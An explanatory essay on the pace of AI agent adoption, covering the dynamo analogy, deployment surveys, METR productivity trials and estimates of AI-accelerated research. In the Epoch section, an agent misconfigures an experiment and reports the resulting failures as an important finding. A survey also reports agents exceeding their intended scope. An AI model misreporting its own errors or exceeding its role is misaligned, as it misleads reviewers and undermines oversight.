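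The economic historian Paul David made the comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which he wrote to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899 and passed half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

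In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts connected each machine to a shaft. Friction in the shafts and belts wasted power, so owners built compact, multi-storey buildings and placed the machines that used the most power closest to the engine. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with electric motors and keeping the shafts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then use light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. They could also stop one machine without stopping the rest.

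Few owners would tear down a working factory to get these advantages. Electricity was also expensive until the 1910s, and architects and engineers had to learn to design the new kind of plant. So about forty years passed between Edison's power station and the jump in productivity, although nobody had to discover new physics.

David suggested that computers would follow a similar path, and American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. The comparison is weaker for AI, because much of the delay came from the long life of buildings and shafts. A company can change its software and its employees' permissions much faster than it can replace a factory.

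### Can an agent start work like a new employee?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use David's account to argue that invention, product development and adoption run at different speeds. An AI company can release a better model within months. A firm that turns the model into a product for tax advisers can learn much of what goes wrong only from people using it in tax offices. The advisers must then change their habits, contracts and procedures for checking work. Faster invention does little to shorten these later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as hospitals' experience suggests.

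People who expect faster change reply that an agent could adapt to the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "drop-in remote workers" in his 2024 essay. A company that hires an accountant provides a login and a manager, and the accountant learns the rest in a few weeks. The company doesn't have to rebuild its accounts department. If an agent could learn a job the same way, most integration work would disappear.

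The reply is strongest on connecting AI to existing software. IBM's Watson stopped working with MD Anderson's records when the hospital changed its software, but an agent that reads the screen and uses the keyboard can operate almost any program a person can. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those gains are quick, but the model still makes more mistakes with ordinary software than a company would accept from an employee.

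Companies also rely on employees for things that an agent doesn't gain from access to their systems. An employee remembers last month's corrections and can answer for a mistake, and a manager gradually learns how far to trust them. Agents still lack much of the ability to learn on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel considers essential.

An agent doing an accountant's job also resembles an electric motor turning a factory's old shafts. The company gets its accounts sooner but may still wait for the monthly meeting that approves them. Even so, the saving could be much larger than it was in the factories, because most companies spend far more on wages than factory owners spent on power. So agents could matter a great deal before anyone redesigns the work around them, if companies are willing to give them whole jobs.

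### What companies let agents do

In 2025 companies mostly gave agents short, closely supervised tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams whose agents had real users and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in full use or in a pilot. Respondents came from professional networks, an online course and events about agents, so the answers describe teams that had got an agent working, and companies that tried and gave up are mostly missing.

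Among the deployed agents, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs leave less room for errors to compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A person who checks every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests to health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sealed copy of the system.

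When Pan and colleagues asked builders for their top priority, 38% chose "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The researchers conclude that reliability is the main obstacle. But the category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more users, so the 38% slightly overstates the share of builders who put reliability first. Of the teams interviewed, seven had trouble testing their agents thoroughly, five found that errors increased with task complexity, and five had to limit what their agents did because of old software or security rules.

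The teams limited the damage from errors in several ways:

- An agent that investigates faults could read the live system and write a report, but an engineer had to make the repair.
- Agents with permission to change things worked on a copy, and the change had to pass automatic checks before it went live.
- One team gave its agent a small set of approved commands that kept it away from the details of the live system.
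- Another gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.
- Many teams released their agents to employees first, because employees could spot errors and the errors cost less.

Despite these limits, teams reported that agents taking minutes per task were still about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before. Of the builders who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, though they may be biased because they had built it.

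Frequent model releases created extra work. Teams had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, and these could stop working with a newer model, so some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, just before the improvement in coding agents that changed Andrej Karpathy's mind. The clearest later evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced. Hong found in November that their successors still fell short of Epoch's standard.

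A busy reviewer could miss some of the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one.

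The average also understates what Epoch has automated, because the researchers removed a basic charting task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As models improve, companies will probably hand over more work this way, one task at a time. Epoch's staff work almost entirely on computers. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the newest model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

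### Surveys and official statistics

Surveys about companies' trust in agents seem to contradict one another, mainly because their respondents differ. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems after automatic checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Few companies change such a policy within a month, so the fall probably has more to do with who answered. Because the 56% includes companies that were only preparing to allow such changes, it is also a poor estimate of how many allow them today.

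Companies outside the technology industry are much more cautious. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not take actions. Such an agent can report that stock is low, but a person has to order more.

Other surveys suggest that some companies have given agents more freedom than they can control. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the analyst firm EMA. The 65% includes any company that has ever seen an agent exceed its intended role, so a company with one harmless incident in a million tasks counts the same as one with an incident every day. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI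 could act on its own. Companies that sell control software benefit from results like these, and managers who want better controls may already have adequate ones.

Official statistics are less dramatic but more representative. In August 2025 just under 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. When the Bureau broadened the question later that year to include any business function, about 17% said yes. Most American businesses are very small, so the share of employees who work for a business using AI was higher.

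The Danish government's detailed records of pay and hours allow a better test of AI's effects. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched them with survey answers from 25,000 workers in occupations that chatbots could help with. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no significant effect on pay or hours. The data end in 2024, before agents became useful.

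National productivity figures can't reveal an effect this small. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used all of it to produce more, output per hour would rise by 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year over three years. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of nearly 5% in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its long-run average, but single quarters often swing by several points for reasons unrelated to AI. The official statistics so far don't show a transformation, but they don't rule out that one has begun.

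### Developers with and without AI

AI now does much of the engineering, which is the strongest reason to expect it to escape the historical pattern of delay. Better tools have not always kept projects on schedule. Engineers using paper and slide rules built the first nuclear submarine in about the time they had promised, while fusion is still late despite vastly better tools. But none of those engineers had a tool that could take over whole parts of the job, as AI can.

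Anthropic reports that AI was writing about 90% of its code in 2025, and Google reports that AI is writing half of its new code in 2026. Anthropic's staff now produce about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. The shares are lower outside the AI companies. In early 2026, one coding agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software.

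These figures measure output, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. Some of the new code may also be for things that weren't worth writing before. In its survey on AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked people to distinguish speed from value, meaning how much their team would care about the results.

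METR has also tested how AI affects programmers' speed. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. Poor code quality may be part of the reason. When METR gave an agent some of the same tasks, its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

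METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

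The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Participants who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. METR therefore considers the results very weak evidence of how large the gain was, though it thinks AI was probably helping by early 2026.

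METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants the same task, so that they could not choose their own. They had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an older AI model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check the result by timing the program.

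The trials don't support a single figure for how much AI speeds up programming, but they do show that programmers' own impressions are unreliable and that the 19% slowdown found in early 2025 is out of date. Companies have since replaced the models behind that result several times, so it isn't good evidence against AI in late 2026.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies want to know how fast their research as a whole is moving, which is harder to measure than how long a programmer takes on one task. The simplest method is to ask employees. Anthropic based a risk report partly on such a survey, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a later Anthropic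 figure. Its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were right, and would like to survey employees who clearly understand the different meanings of "productive".

Even a true fourfold gain for employees would not make research four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple economic model, progress depends on labour L and computing power C:

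progress = √L × √C

Assuming that labour and computing power matter equally, progress only doubles if AI quadruples the effective amount of labour while computing power stays the same. The gain is smaller if computing power matters more. This helps explain how an AI company could report large gains per employee and much smaller ones for its research as a whole.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers the best outside evidence. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), their main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance, which implies that the pace would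 have risen by only about 20% without it. They found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

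Still, any acceleration changes forecasts. If the pace really has doubled, a result that the old trend placed four years away would now take two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

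Mowshowitz's extrapolation assumes that AI will soon be able to do the parts of research it now does badly. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it was a substantial step forward on tasks that a computer can check, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Anthropic itself says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is far behind them at choosing which goals to pursue.

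Epoch's tests support the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. An agent can work by trial and error once people have chosen a problem and a way to measure success, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth doing. If AI cannot do this well, people will have to, and faster experiments will give them more decisions to make.

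### Waiting that faster engineering does not shorten

Outside AI companies, much of the time between a demonstration and routine use goes on waiting. Suppose AI can speed up a share s of a project's total time by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before. The project as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of the time AI can speed up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
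|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting, even instant engineering can only halve the total. At the median delay ratio of the 21 famous claims, a project promised in six years would take at least eleven. If AI doubled the speed of half the work, those eleven years would shrink to a little over eight. To meet the original six-year promise, AI would have to make that half about eleven times as fast.

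Developing a language model takes mostly software and computing power, so it belongs near the top of the table, while fusion belongs much lower. An AI could design a better alloy for a reactor wall in an afternoon, but engineers would still need a source of fusion neutrons and years of exposure to find out how the alloy ages. Simulation can replace some physical tests, as it did for Waymo's cars, but engineers need real measurements to check the simulation.

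Regulators and customers cause other delays. Utah's acne pilot has to treat a set number of patients before doctors can reduce their checks. Agents can shorten paperwork, as the one that prepares requests to health insurers does, but the insurer still decides when to answer. Customers may also replace their contracts and record systems only every ten years or so. AI could make replacement much cheaper because coding agents can move old data, rewrite connections and test the results, which would have helped MD Anderson with its Watson project.

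Trust takes time because it depends on a record of use. Suppose a bank will let an agent change its live systems unsupervised only if the bank is 95% confident that fewer than one change in 10,000 will cause serious damage. By the formula used for driverless cars, the agent has to make about 30,000 changes (3 ÷ 0.0001) without a serious failure. At 100 changes a day, this takes 300 days. The bank can go faster by running the agent on a copy of its systems, provided the copy behaves like the original. But AI companies release new models several times a year, and each one may fail in different ways, so a cautious bank would have to restart the count before it had finished testing the old model.
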